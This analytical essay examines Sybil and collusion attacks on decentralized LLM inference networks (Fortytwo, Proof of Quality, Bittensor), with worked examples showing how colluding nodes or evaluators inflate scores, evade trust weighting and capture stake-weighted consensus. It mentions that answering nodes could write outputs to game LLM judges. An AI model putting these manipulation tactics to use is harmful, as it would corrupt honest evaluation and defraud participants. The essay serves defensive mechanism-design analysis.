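In the published version of the formula, adding a second node cuts its owner's income by about 99%, even if the two never collude. The conclusion that attacks can't be profitable is therefore largely a result of how the formula is written. If the threshold is restored, open collusion still earns little, but two nodes that stay below the threshold earn twice as much as one.

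The formula is also hard to apply in practice. The product has to cover only the operator's own nodes, because if it covered the whole swarm, every honest node would earn almost nothing too. But the network doesn't identify which nodes belong to one operator, and if it did, it could count them as one node instead.

The cost formulas don't support the claim. Every honest newcomer pays the same entry cost as a Sybil node. If one node can earn that cost back over time, five nodes that stay below the threshold can each do the same. A longer test makes the attack more expensive, but it discourages an honest operator with one node just as much. Entry costs should be compared with the income a node can expect over its lifetime, but the developers' condition compares them only with operating costs.

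One operator may also have lower costs than several operators. The formula includes the cost of *k* separate runs of the model, but an operator can run it once and submit reworded versions of the answer through all the nodes. The slashing term subtracts reputation from a sum of money, and Larin and colleagues do not say how to convert one into the other.

Finally, the calculation counts only the rewards that the network pays. A company that would gain from a favourable answer about its own product might accept a loss on its nodes. The developers say an attacker may aim to make a chosen answer win, but their revenue formula doesn't include any gain from doing so.

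### Reputation across many nodes

Splitting a fixed sum of money among several accounts doesn't create more money. Reputation works differently, because each new node earns its own.

Suppose a node agrees with the final ranking on 80% of its verdicts and its answers win 20% of rounds. If judging and answering count equally, its reputation settles at 0.50. If its operator replaces it with five copies that judge equally well and split its wins, each copy wins 4% of rounds and its reputation settles at 0.42. The copies' reputations total 2.10, so the operator has more than four times as much influence as before without improving the model.

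Larin and colleagues cap each node's reputation to prevent any participant from gaining too much power. But the cap applies to each node separately, so an operator who has reached it can gain more influence only by adding nodes. The cap effectively restrains only honest operators who keep to one node.

The developers also argue that nobody can buy reputation because the network ties it to a node's cryptographic identity. But Fortytwo's documentation says that reputation belongs to a wallet, that owners can export its private key, and that whoever has the key controls the account. An attacker could therefore buy the keys of established nodes, although this would be risky because the seller might secretly keep a copy.

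Reputation also grows through agreement with the consensus, so it strengthens whichever side already controls the result. Suppose an operator runs 18 Sybil nodes against 17 honest ones, all with a judging score of 0.80, and the final ranking follows the side with more total weight. The Sybil nodes then agree with the ranking every time. If the honest nodes agree half the time, as they would by chance, and each round keeps 90% of the old score, then after ten rounds the Sybil nodes rise to 0.93 and the honest ones drop to 0.60. On judging scores alone, the operator's share of the total weight grows from 51% to 62%. The operator could then withdraw six nodes and still control the result with a minority of the nodes, 12 out of 29.

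Under the staking rules of 2026, such an operator could also collect the stakes that honest judges forfeit for straying from the consensus.

The same process protects the network when honest nodes start with a clear majority, because dissenting Sybil nodes lose reputation. To protect the network in both cases, reputation would have to depend on something the voters don't control. Larin and colleagues mention comparing nodes' rankings with known correct answers that the network keeps hidden, but they don't say how often it would do this, and their reputation formulas include no term for it.

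### The experiment with bad judges

The developers ran one experiment on dishonest nodes. They replaced a growing share of the swarm with Byzantine nodes, which submitted random or adversarial rankings. Accuracy declined gradually and stayed above 70% with up to 30% Byzantine nodes. Larin and colleagues conclude that reputation weighting lets the network tolerate more Byzantine nodes than the classical limit of one third.

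The stated result doesn't show that the swarm exceeds the classical limit, because 30% is less than one third. In a swarm of 35, 30% means ten bad nodes, and the classical limit allows eleven. The experiment also measured whether the chosen answer was correct, whereas the classical limit concerns agreement among honest nodes.

It would also not be remarkable for a ranking to survive when more than a third of the judges are bad. Suppose honest judges pick the better answer 80% of the time and adversarial judges do so 20% of the time. With 30% adversarial judges, 62% of all verdicts are still correct, and with 40%, 56% are. In this simple case, the better answer keeps its advantage until half the judges are adversarial, even if every vote has the same weight. Random judges do less harm than adversarial ones because their errors favour no particular answer. Larin and colleagues don't give separate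 figures for random and adversarial judges, so the result may reflect resistance to ordinary noise more than resistance to attackers.

The Fortytwo paper also calls accuracy above 70% usable but doesn't name the benchmark. If it was GPQA Diamond, a fall from 85.90% to 70% would mean about 31 more wrong answers out of 198. The swarm would then be only slightly more accurate than the majority vote, which scored 68.69% without any bad nodes.

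More importantly, the experiment tested bad rankings, not the full Sybil attack. The developers don't describe the bad nodes as promoting one another's answers, taking turns to stay below the collusion threshold, or building up reputation before they cheat. The mutual-support penalty therefore hasn't been tested against nodes that collude to support one another.

### Voting rules that resist false names

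Economists and computer scientists have asked more generally whether any voting rule can remove the incentive to vote under several names. They call a rule false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) also required participation, which means that no voter ever benefits from abstaining. He found that very few rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike meet both conditions.

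The case of two options shows why. Suppose A and B each have at least one vote. If another vote for A raised A's chances, a supporter of A would open a second account and cast it. If it lowered A's chances, that supporter would do better not to vote. To avoid both incentives, the extra vote must not change A's chances. A then has the same chance of winning at 34 votes to 1 as at 1 to 1, which is 50% because the rule treats the options equally.

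With two options, the only sensible rule left is to pick a unanimous winner and otherwise flip a coin. For more than two options, Conitzer proved that every such rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability, and otherwise draws two options at random and chooses between them by the same unanimity test. Such a rule would be useless for a panel of AI models, where a single mistaken node could turn a near-unanimous verdict into a coin flip.

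Fortytwo isn't strictly subject to this theorem because it weights votes by reputation. But a new node can earn reputation too, so the weights make an extra vote expensive rather than impossible. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, studied what happens when extra votes have a price. In their model, each voter gains 1 if the preferred option wins and 0 otherwise. The first vote is free, and every additional one costs *c*. The best rule for two options still picks a unanimous winner. If both options have votes and A has at least as many as B, A wins with probability

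$$P_A = \min\left\{1,\; \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(x_A - x_B)\right\}$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the numbers of votes. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most *c*, which is exactly what it costs, so buying one never pays. With *c* at 0.15, a 5–3 lead wins 80% of the time and a 5–1 lead always wins. The rule leaves the result to chance only when the vote is close, and as the number of voters grows, close votes become rarer. Wagman and Conitzer proved that the probability of choosing the majority's favourite approaches 1.

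However, *c* is the cost of an extra node as a fraction of what the voter stands to gain. If an extra node costs one dollar and the attacker gains two dollars when an answer wins, *c* is 0.5 and ordinary majority voting is safe. If the attacker gains 1,000 dollars, *c* is 0.001. In a swarm of 35 nodes, an answer with a 25–10 lead could then win only 51.5% of the time under the best false-name-proof rule. A fixed entry test therefore can't protect every question equally, and one that is enough for a trivial query may be far too cheap to protect a query on which a lot of money depends.

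Collusion among separate operators makes the problem worse because they can share the cost. Wagman and Conitzer give the example of a 2–2 tie with *c* at 0.15. If each supporter of A buys one extra vote, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.30 for a payment of 0.15. A rule that also prevents this has to respond even more weakly to the vote:

$$P_A = \min\left\{1,\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \sum_{k=x_B}^{x_A-1} \frac{c}{k}\right\}$$

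With the same 25–10 lead and *c* at 0.15, A would be certain to win under the rule for single attackers but would win only 64% of the time under this one. If *c* is 0.1 and each voter prefers A with a probability between one third and two thirds, this rule picks the minority's option at least 40% of the time, even as the number of voters grows without limit.

Both rules also assume that an extra identity has a net cost to its owner. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) points out that blockchain voting schemes often make participation costly to deter duplicates while also paying people to vote. Fortytwo's nodes likewise pay for entry and computing but earn tokens when they win rounds. To attract honest operators, the network must let good nodes earn more than they cost to run. An operator can then profit from adding another good node even without rigging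 any votes. In Wagman and Conitzer's model, this makes the cost *c* negative, and no rule that encourages participation can remove the incentive to add more identities.

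## Proof of Quality networks and dishonest evaluators

In a Proof of Quality network, one node answers the user's query and several evaluators, which run much smaller models, score the answer. The combined score sets the answering node's pay. An operator who controls that node and enough of the evaluators can therefore earn more without improving the answer.

Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Proof of Quality* as a substitute for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a node ran a given model but takes far more computation. They wrote that such proofs were feasible only for models with a few layers. That is no longer true, but the proofs are still slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, so a 100-token answer would take about three days. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the proofs also cover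 a version of the model with simplified arithmetic, and an honest provider can't produce a proof if the model it actually runs gives a different output. Other checks repeat the computation, but the checker then needs the model's weights, the full input and the random seed. A network of open models could supply these, but a customer of a closed model never has them.

Proof of Quality doesn't establish which model ran. Zhang and colleagues argue that users pay for a satisfactory answer, not for the computation behind it. The network therefore depends entirely on the scores being honest and measuring quality.

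### The same scoring model on every evaluator

In the 2024 protocol, every evaluator runs the same cross-encoder, a small model that reads the query and the answer together and returns a score. As in Fortytwo's early version, encryption prevents copying, here by hiding the scores until *k* of them are in. The network averages the scores to get $\bar{s}$ and pays the answering node a fraction $\exp(-\alpha(U-\bar{s}))$ of the full reward, where *U* is the highest possible score. The evaluators split a separate payment, of which evaluator *i* receives

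$$h_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\beta(s_i-\bar{s})^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\beta(s_j-\bar{s})^2\right)}$$

An evaluator earns more the closer its score $s_i$ is to the average. This makes sense because the cross-encoder is deterministic. Honest evaluators all get the same score, so an evaluator with a different score must have produced it some other way. For the same reason, ten honest evaluators provide no more evidence about the answer than one.

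Zhang and colleagues prove that guessing is unprofitable for a single evaluator when all the others run the model. Their theorem requires a small $\beta$, but the formula needs a large one, because with $\beta$ near zero everyone gets almost the same share, including the guesser. The proof also doesn't cover evaluators who lie together. Suppose the model gives an answer 3 out of 10, but six of ten evaluators report 10. The average is 7.2, which is closer to the liars' score than to the honest one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, each liar earns 2.7 times as much as an honest evaluator. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the answering node's share of the full reward rises from 25% to 57%. Encryption doesn't prevent this if one operator runs all six, since the operator already knows their scores.

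The scores were also a poor guide to quality. Zhang and colleagues compared them with GPT-4's ratings of five models' answers to 100 questions. The correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, ranged from −0.06 to 0.35 depending on which model answered.

### Different models, still paid to agree

A team at DGrid AI developed the later versions and ran the tests of them. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference*, subtracted a charge for slowness from each node's reward. For the answering node,

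$$R = \alpha Q - \beta C$$

where *Q* is the average score and *C* is the node's latency, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They also used three different scoring models. Honest evaluators could now disagree, so a score far from the average no longer proved misconduct, but the network still paid evaluators for being close to it.

In a simulation of 5,000 rounds, the best evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the measured quality of the answers, and it earned an average of 0.856 per round. Another evaluator earned 0.834 even though it tended to prefer worse answers (its correlation was −0.24). It was fast and its scores stayed near the average, and the formula rewards only those two things. Tian and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the mechanism rewards diversity, but the formula has no term for diversity.

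Everyone in this simulation was honest. The team introduced dishonest evaluators in January 2026, together with other ways of combining the scores.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Suppose five honest evaluators give a poor answer scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.35, and two colluders give it 1.00. The colluders raise the mean from 0.28 to 0.49, but the median, or middle score, is 0.30 with or without them.

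A trimmed mean discards an equal number of scores at each end and averages the rest. If the network drops one from each end, it removes the 0.20 and one of the two 1.00s, and the result is still 0.44. If it drops two from each end, only 0.30, 0.30 and 0.35 remain, and the result is 0.32. The trim must therefore be at least as large as the group of colluders. (With seven scores, the network has to trim at least 29% from each end to remove two.)

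| Colluders scoring 1.00 | Mean | Trimmed mean, one from each end | Trimmed mean, two from each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.675 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The median depends on how many scores lie on each side of it, not on how extreme they are, so colluders who are outnumbered can push it no higher than the highest honest score. Four colluders raise the median from 0.30 to 0.35, which can still matter in a close contest. With five, the two middle scores are 0.35 and 1.00, and the median jumps to 0.675. A sixth colluder gives them full control of the median, making it worse than the mean, which still reflects the honest scores to some extent. Bittensor, a network that weights votes by stake, clips high scores for a similar reason.

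Whether colluders stay in the minority depends on how easily they can open accounts. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined feedback records in ERC-8004, an open system in which accounts rate AI agents. It flagged 96.3% of the records on one blockchain and 92.6% on another as the work of Sybil accounts. On the second blockchain, records presented as coming from paying customers were no less likely to be flagged than the rest. A median of such ratings would mostly reflect what the Sybil accounts' operators wanted.

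The median also cannot correct an honest mistake that most evaluators share. If five honest evaluators all score a fluent but false answer at about 0.90, the median is also about 0.90. Evaluators may also agree because they share scoring instructions. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the structure of a shared rubric accounted for 62% of the agreement among LLM evaluators.

### Five evaluators without an attack

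Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, tested these rules on 200 examples of answering questions about a passage and 200 of summarizing news articles. Five small language models, with 1.1 to 3.8 billion parameters, produced 2,000 outputs. The team measured quality by how many words an output shared with a reference answer. This works well for short factual answers but less well for summaries, which can be good without using the same words.

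Two of the five evaluators that scored the outputs were cross-encoders. The other three were bi-encoders, which convert each text separately into a list of numbers and measure how similar the two lists are. Deviation in the table is the average distance from the consensus as a fraction of the scale.

| Evaluator | Correlation with quality | Average deviation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder, STS-paraphrase | 0.754 | 0.090 | 0.910 |
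| Bi-encoder, STS-MiniLM | 0.737 | 0.094 | 0.900 |
| Bi-encoder, STS-stsb | 0.733 | 0.087 | 0.896 |
| Cross-encoder, CE-MiniLM | 0.392 | 0.101 | 0.890 |
| Cross-encoder, CE-DeBERTa | −0.487 | 0.213 | 0.496 |

CE-DeBERTa was the worst evaluator and also deviated most, so its deviation reflected a real problem. Deviation was much less useful for detecting CE-MiniLM, which was far less accurate than the bi-encoders but deviated barely more and earned nearly as much.

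The penalty for slowness also weakened the link between quality and reward for the answering nodes. TinyLlama, the fastest model, earned 0.630 per round with a quality of 0.205. Llama-3.2-3B earned only slightly more, 0.682, although its quality was much higher at 0.541.

Before adding any attackers, the team combined all five scores for each output and checked how well the result tracked quality.

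| Rule | Both tasks | Question answering | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.581 | 0.742 | 0.514 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.725 | 0.844 | 0.545 |
| Median | 0.748 | 0.865 | 0.542 |

The median did much better than the mean and almost as well as the best evaluator alone, partly because three of the five evaluators were bi-encoders of similar accuracy. The median of five scores always lies within the range of any three of them, so it stayed within the range of the bi-encoders' scores whatever the cross-encoders reported. If three of the evaluators had been like CE-DeBERTa, the median would have stayed within the range of their bad scores, whatever the other two reported.

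### Four dishonest evaluators out of five

To simulate attacks, the team made a randomly chosen share of the five evaluators dishonest and ran 5,000 rounds per setting. In each round, three of the five evaluators scored one output. The team tried several shares but gives exact results only for 80%, or four of the five evaluators. The table shows how much the answering nodes' average reward changed compared with no attack.

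| Attack by the dishonest evaluators | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Trust-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add random noise to every score | −1.1% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Make a larger change now and then, up or down at random | −2.2% | −0.8% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lower every score by a fixed amount | −52.1% | −57.2% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raise every score by a fixed amount | +39.3% | +44.9% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

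The trimmed mean and the median match because, with three scores, dropping the highest and the lowest leaves only the middle one.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the median and the trimmed mean reduce the effect of noise and occasional manipulation. The average reward is a weak test of this, because if evaluators overrate half of the outputs by three points and underrate the other half by three, the average barely changes even though every payment is wrong. Testing whether the median protects individual payments would require the correlation between scores and quality during the attack, but the published correlations come from rounds without attackers.

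The median did worse than the mean against evaluators who all lie in the same direction. This was unavoidable in the reported setting, where four of the five evaluators were dishonest, because any panel of three had at least two dishonest members and the middle score always came from one of them. The mean did slightly better because it still counted the honest evaluator's score, and that evaluator was on the panel 60% of the time. The team acknowledges that the median needs an honest majority, and describes the higher rewards under boosting as payout inflation that could encourage answering nodes and evaluators to collude.

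Small panels can also let a minority of evaluators control the result. With two dishonest evaluators in the pool of five, both end up on the same panel of three in 30% of rounds and determine its median. If all five score every output, the two are always outnumbered. Larger panels reduce this risk, but slowly. In a large network where 40% of evaluators are dishonest, they would hold a majority on 35% of three-member panels and 27% of nine-member panels.

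Larger panels also reduce evaluators' rewards. When the team increased the panel from one evaluator to five, the average evaluator reward fell from 0.935 to 0.808, while the answering nodes' reward hardly changed. A lone evaluator always agrees with the consensus because its own score is the consensus. An operator who wants steady rewards for its evaluators would therefore prefer a panel of one, which offers no protection against a dishonest evaluator.

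The attackers' share stayed fixed throughout each simulation. The team did not test an operator who keeps adding Sybil nodes, and lists this as a limitation.

### Trust weights and the half-scale threshold

The trust-weighted mean gives each evaluator a weight $w_e$ that depends on its past scores. After each round, the network updates it:

$$w_e \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(w_e\,(1+\lambda(0.5-d_e)),\; w_{\min},\; w_{\max}\right)$$

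Here $d_e$ is the distance between the evaluator's score and the consensus, as a fraction of the scale, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the weight changes. The clip function keeps the weight between a minimum and a maximum. An evaluator loses weight only if its score is more than half the scale away from the consensus, and gains weight at any smaller distance.

In the example with two colluders, the mean is 0.486, so their scores of 1.00 are 0.514 away, just over the threshold. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, each colluder loses 0.14% of its weight in the first round, while the honest evaluators gain between 2.1% and 3.6%. If every evaluator kept giving the same scores, the consensus would move towards the honest group and the colluders would lose weight faster. But the colluders can avoid this by scoring 0.75. Even if the consensus fell to the honest mean of 0.28, they would be only 0.47 away, within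 the threshold. Their weights would rise to the maximum along with everyone else's, and the consensus would settle at 0.41.

The 0.5 threshold explains why the trust-weighted mean did almost exactly as badly as the ordinary mean in all four attacks. Honest evaluators deviated by only 0.087 to 0.213 on average, so even CE-DeBERTa, which tended to prefer worse outputs, would usually have gained trust. Tian and colleagues report that many weights can rise to the maximum, where they no longer distinguish one evaluator from another. They also point out that the weights help determine the consensus that determines the weights, a feedback loop like the one in Fortytwo's reputation system.

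In March 2026, the team published a version that combines several measures of quality, in *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists trust weighting among the most effective defences against attack. It supports this with charts but gives no table of results, so the claim is hard to reconcile with the January figures, in which trust weighting made almost no difference.

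### What happens to a correct dissenter

Suppose six evaluators give a false answer 0.90 and a seventh, which detects the error, gives it 0.10. The mean score is 0.79. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the correct evaluator loses 1.9% of its weight and the other six gain 3.9% each. Before the charge for slowness, it earns 0.31 for the round, while the others earn 0.89 each. Using the median instead makes this worse, because the consensus becomes 0.90. The dissenter then loses 3% of its weight and earns 0.20, while the others earn the maximum of 1.00.

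A milder dissenter keeps its trust because of the half-scale threshold, but still loses pay. Lowering the threshold to catch more colluders would also catch more correct dissenters, since the formula uses only the distance from the consensus.

None of the DGrid AI papers tests an evaluator that is right when most others are wrong. The January paper does suggest basing trust on more than deviation, for example by occasionally giving evaluators tasks with known answers or checking whether disagreement follows the type of model. The March paper adds evidence that agreement can mislead. One of its quality measures scored how closely evaluators agreed about an output. On question answering, this measure had a correlation of −0.553 with quality, so answers with more agreement tended to be worse. On summaries, the correlation was weakly positive at 0.188.

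A likely reason is that CE-DeBERTa tended to give good answers low scores, so the evaluators could disagree more about good answers than bad ones. When Tian and colleagues removed agreement and another unreliable measure from the combined score, its overall correlation with quality rose from 0.513 to 0.760, slightly above the best single evaluator's 0.754. That small lead might not persist on new outputs, because the team chose what to remove using the same outputs on which it measured the improvement.

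In June, *PoQ-Judge* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) supplied a known reference answer in 5% of rounds and used it to adjust how much each quality measure counted. One method increased the weight of similarity to the reference by a factor of 4.7 and cut the weight of agreement to a quarter. But average reward fell from 0.533 to 0.519, because the network still based rewards on the consensus. A network that identifies which scores are accurate must also change what it rewards, or its participants will have a reason to resist the correction.

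Peer prediction is another way to pay evaluators when the correct answers are unknown. It rewards a report for how well it helps predict other participants' reports, not for matching the majority. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that honesty is approximately the best strategy for a participant acting alone when the others are honest, provided there are enough participants and their prior beliefs are drawn independently from the same distribution. The result doesn't cover an operator with many nodes, because its nodes don't act alone and their beliefs aren't independent.

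### Scoring without a reference answer

The evaluators in the January experiments compared each output with a reference answer, which a live network doesn't have when a user asks a new question. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tested four larger LLM judges with and without a reference answer on 1,500 questions. They rated the correct answer 4 or 5 out of 5 in 97.5% of cases with the reference answer and in 73.3% without it.

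PoQ-Judge tries to close this gap with small models trained to score an output using the query but no reference answer. The largest has 184 million parameters and was trained on 45,000 examples scored by GPT-4 and another 1,400 scored by GPT-4o-mini. On 300 test outputs, its scores correlated with quality at 0.747, about as well as those of the earlier evaluators that used the reference. This came mostly from question answering, where the correlation was 0.830. For summaries it was only 0.199, and Tian and colleagues attribute this low result mainly to the way they measured quality.

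They acknowledge that the new judges may inherit GPT-4o-mini's blind spots. If every evaluator node ran one of these judges, the median score would reflect those blind spots too. They also haven't tested whether an answering node can write outputs designed to get an undeserved high score from the judge. An operator who found a way to do this could inflate their scores without any dishonest evaluators.

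## Bittensor and voting weight based on stake

Bittensor weights each node's vote by the number of tokens it has staked. A node with 20,000 staked tokens has ten times the influence of a node with 2,000, so an operator gains no influence by dividing a stake among more accounts. But anyone who controls more than half of the stake controls the result.

Bittensor is an open network that runs on its own blockchain and pays for machine-learning work. It consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work, such as translation or answering prompts. A subnet's owner defines the task and how to judge it. Miners do the work, and validators test and score them. Token holders who don't run a node can stake their tokens behind a validator, which adds to the validator's voting weight and earns them part of its income.

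By default, a subnet pays out about every 72 minutes. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, as of July 2026, 18% of each payout goes to the subnet's owner, 41% to the miners, and 41% to the validators and the people who staked with them. An algorithm called Yuma Consensus sets how much each miner and validator receives.

Each subnet has had its own token, called alpha, since February 2025. A validator's voting weight is its alpha stake plus 0.18 times its stake in TAO, the token of the whole network. For example, a validator with 10,000 alpha and 50,000 TAO has a weight of 19,000. Weights below 1,000 are not counted, and by default only the 128 nodes with the highest weight may score miners.

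### From scores to payments

Yuma Consensus first rescales each validator's scores so that they add up to 1. It then calculates a ceiling for every miner, using formulas set out in Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*. The ceiling for miner *j* is the highest score *w* that enough stake supports:

$$\overline{W}_j = \max\left\{w : \sum_{i:\, W_{ij} \ge w} S_i \ge \kappa\right\}$$

Here $S_i$ is validator *i*'s share of the stake, $W_{ij}$ is the score it gives miner *j*, and $\kappa$ is 0.5 by default. This works like an ordinary median, except that it counts tokens instead of evaluators. The algorithm clips any score above the ceiling down to it, which gives $\overline{W}_{ij}$, and leaves lower scores alone. Miner *j* then receives this share of the miners' money:

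$$I_j = \frac{\sum_i S_i \overline{W}_{ij}}{\sum_k \sum_i S_i \overline{W}_{ik}}$$

Validators earn money through bonds. A validator's bond with a miner is its share of all the stake-weighted support that the miner received:

$$B_{ij} = \frac{S_i \overline{W}_{ij}}{\sum_k S_k \overline{W}_{kj}} \qquad\qquad D_i = \sum_j B_{ij} I_j$$

$D_i$ is the validator's share of the validators' money, so a validator earns more if it has supported miners that earn well. Bonds move 10% of the way to their new value in each round. The formula uses clipped scores because the penalty for scoring above the ceiling is set to the maximum by default, but a subnet can lower this penalty. According to Bittensor's *bonds_penalty*, the penalty also applies under Yuma3, a variant of the bond calculation that a subnet's owner can switch on.

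### One colluding validator, below and above half

Suppose a subnet has three miners and three validators. Validator C and Miner 3 belong to the same operator, and Miner 3 does poor work. The network ignores the score a node gives itself, but it can't detect that C and Miner 3 have the same owner.

| Validator | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B (honest) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
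| C (colluding) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The payments depend on how much stake C has. The table assumes that bonds have had time to settle.

| C's stake and conduct | Ceilings for Miners 1, 2 and 3 | Miner 3's share of miner pay | C's share of validator pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, scores honestly | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 10% | 40% |
| 40%, colludes | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 15.6% | 6.3% |
| 60%, colludes | 0, 0, 1 | 100% | 93.8% |

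With 40% of the stake, C can't raise Miner 3's ceiling, because only C supports a score above 0.1. Without clipping, Miner 3 would receive 46% of the miners' money. With clipping, it still gets more than the 10% it deserves, because C's scores of zero for the other two miners reduce their totals. But C loses most of its own income because it has no bonds with those miners. Together, C and Miner 3 earn 10.9% of the money paid to miners and validators, compared with 25% if C had been honest.

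With 60% of the stake, C sets every ceiling. The honest validators who support Miners 1 and 2 hold less than half the stake, so the algorithm cuts those miners' scores to zero. The honest validators now incur the penalty that previously fell on the colluder. Miner 3's share of the miners' money jumps from 17.9% when C has 49% of the stake to 100% when C has 51%.

Moving the threshold doesn't help. If C has 45% of the stake, Miner 3 receives 16.8% of the money at $\kappa$ = 0.5. At 0.4, C can approve its own high score, and Miner 3 receives 50.5%. At 0.6, C can veto any score for the other miners by withholding support, and Miner 3 receives all of it. Bittensor's *kappa* states that only the network's central governance can change the threshold, so a subnet's owner can't adjust it to suit an ally.

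Clipping can also lower the pay of an honest validator who recognizes a good miner before the others do. Suppose everyone is honest, but B, with 30% of the stake, correctly judges Miner 2 to be the best and gives it 0.6 and Miner 1 only 0.3. The ceiling cuts B's score for Miner 2 to 0.3, and B's pay settles at 23% instead of 30%. B still gets only 27% in the first round after the others come to agree with it, even though Bittensor describes bonds as a reward for recognizing good miners early. B would get 35% in that round if the subnet had removed the penalty for scores above the ceiling.

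### Why splitting a holding adds no votes

If C divides its 40% among four validators with 10% each, and all four give the same scores, nothing in the second table changes because every formula adds up stake. Bittensor can therefore stop owners from gaining votes by splitting their stake without identifying who owns each validator. Fortytwo, by contrast, gives each new node its own reputation, so it needs a capability test and a way to detect mutual support.

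Under the current rules, an operator who splits weight among several nodes can lose votes. For example, dividing a weight of 3,000 equally among four nodes leaves each with 750, which is below the minimum, so all four lose their influence. The same minimum keeps small independent validators from voting unless they attract stake from others.

The limit of 128 validators creates an exception for large holders. Suppose an operator divides a weight of 600,000 among 100 nodes with 6,000 each. These nodes would take places from validators with less than 6,000, and those displaced could no longer vote. The operator's total weight would stay the same, but its share of the weight that counts would grow. The gain would depend on how much stake the displaced validators had.

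Stake-based voting protects Bittensor against duplicate voters, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying miners, which are the candidates in this system. If two operators each run one equally good miner, each earns half of the miners' money. If one of them registers three more copies and the validators score every miner on its merits, that operator has four of the five miners and earns 80%. Only the subnet's own method of judging could prevent this, for example by detecting duplicate answers.

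### Who held the stake

The protection against splitting does little if one holder, or a few acting together, already has a majority of the stake. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) of FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, measured how concentrated stake was. They collected 6.66 million records, each a daily snapshot of one wallet's stake, rewards and performance on a subnet. The data cover 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025.

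On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and received about 24% of the rewards. Their share of stake ranged from 38% to nearly 100% and was below half on only three subnets. On more than half of the subnets, less than 1% of wallets could together have controlled 51% of the stake. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

The 90% figure overstates the concentration of votes because it includes the wallets of miners, who don't need stake to do their work. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66% of the stake. Lui and Sun also report the sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration. Its median for validators was 0.06, the same as if about 17 holders had equal shares, in which case nine of them would form a majority.

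One person may also have several wallets, which would make control more concentrated than it appears in the data. On the other hand, a validator's stake may come from many people, who can move it elsewhere if they notice misconduct. Until they move it, the validator votes with all of it, so an operator can control a majority of the stake while owning very little of it.

The study ends the day before Bittensor introduced separate tokens for its subnets. Voting weight now depends mainly on who holds a subnet's own token, so these percentages don't describe the network in 2026. The change may have made small subnets easier to capture, because an attacker can buy one subnet's token instead of TAO. But a large purchase would drive up the token's price.

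### What the rewards followed

Lui and Sun also conclude that Bittensor rewards stake more than good work. For miners, the correlation between performance and reward was 0.10 to 0.30 on most subnets, while the correlation between stake and reward was 0.50 to 0.80.

The evidence for this is weak because it measures a miner's performance by trust, which Bittensor defines as the share of a miner's support that remains after clipping. If every validator agrees that a miner is nearly useless, the miner loses nothing to clipping and has perfect trust. Trust therefore measures agreement among validators rather than quality, so a low correlation with pay is expected. A miner's own stake doesn't appear in the formula for its pay, so the other correlation may exist simply because miners who earn tokens and keep them staked have more stake.

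Lui and Sun propose three ways to tie rewards more closely to performance. They tested these by recalculating past rewards as if the new rules had applied.

| Proposal | Largest rise in the correlation between miners' performance and pay |
|---|---|
| Adjust the split between miners and validators by performance | 0.04 |
| Mix the trust score into each miner's rank | 0.36 |
| Add a bonus of up to 20% for performance | 0.009 |

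Mixing in trust had by far the largest effect, but at full strength it almost removed the link between stake and pay. It would also pay a useless miner as much as an excellent one if the validators agreed about both. Bittensor no longer calculates trust for miners, so the proposal would need a different measure anyway.

### Caps that reward splitting

Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's voting weight to make a majority harder to assemble. The cap would sit at the 88th percentile, so the richest 12% of wallets would all count the same as the wallet just below them. When they applied it to daily, weekly and monthly snapshots, the median share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1–2% to about 20%. Softer rules, which count large holdings at a declining rate, only doubled or tripled that share.

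These figures assume that holders would not split their tokens among more wallets. If the cap is 1,000 tokens per wallet, a holder with 10,000 tokens in one wallet has 1,000 votes, but can get back to 10,000 by dividing the tokens evenly among ten wallets. The declining rates have the same weakness. In one version tested, a wallet's weight is the square root of its stake, so 10,000 tokens count as 100 votes in one wallet but as 1,000 votes when spread evenly over 100 wallets.

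The snapshots can't show this problem because they were taken when nobody had a reason to split a holding across wallets. Lui and Sun measured how many wallets a majority would need, but under a cap a single holder could supply many of those wallets. Any rule that gives large holdings less weight per token gives holders a reason to split them. A cap would therefore work only if the network could identify owners, and Douceur showed that this is impractical without a central authority.

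### The premise of an honest majority

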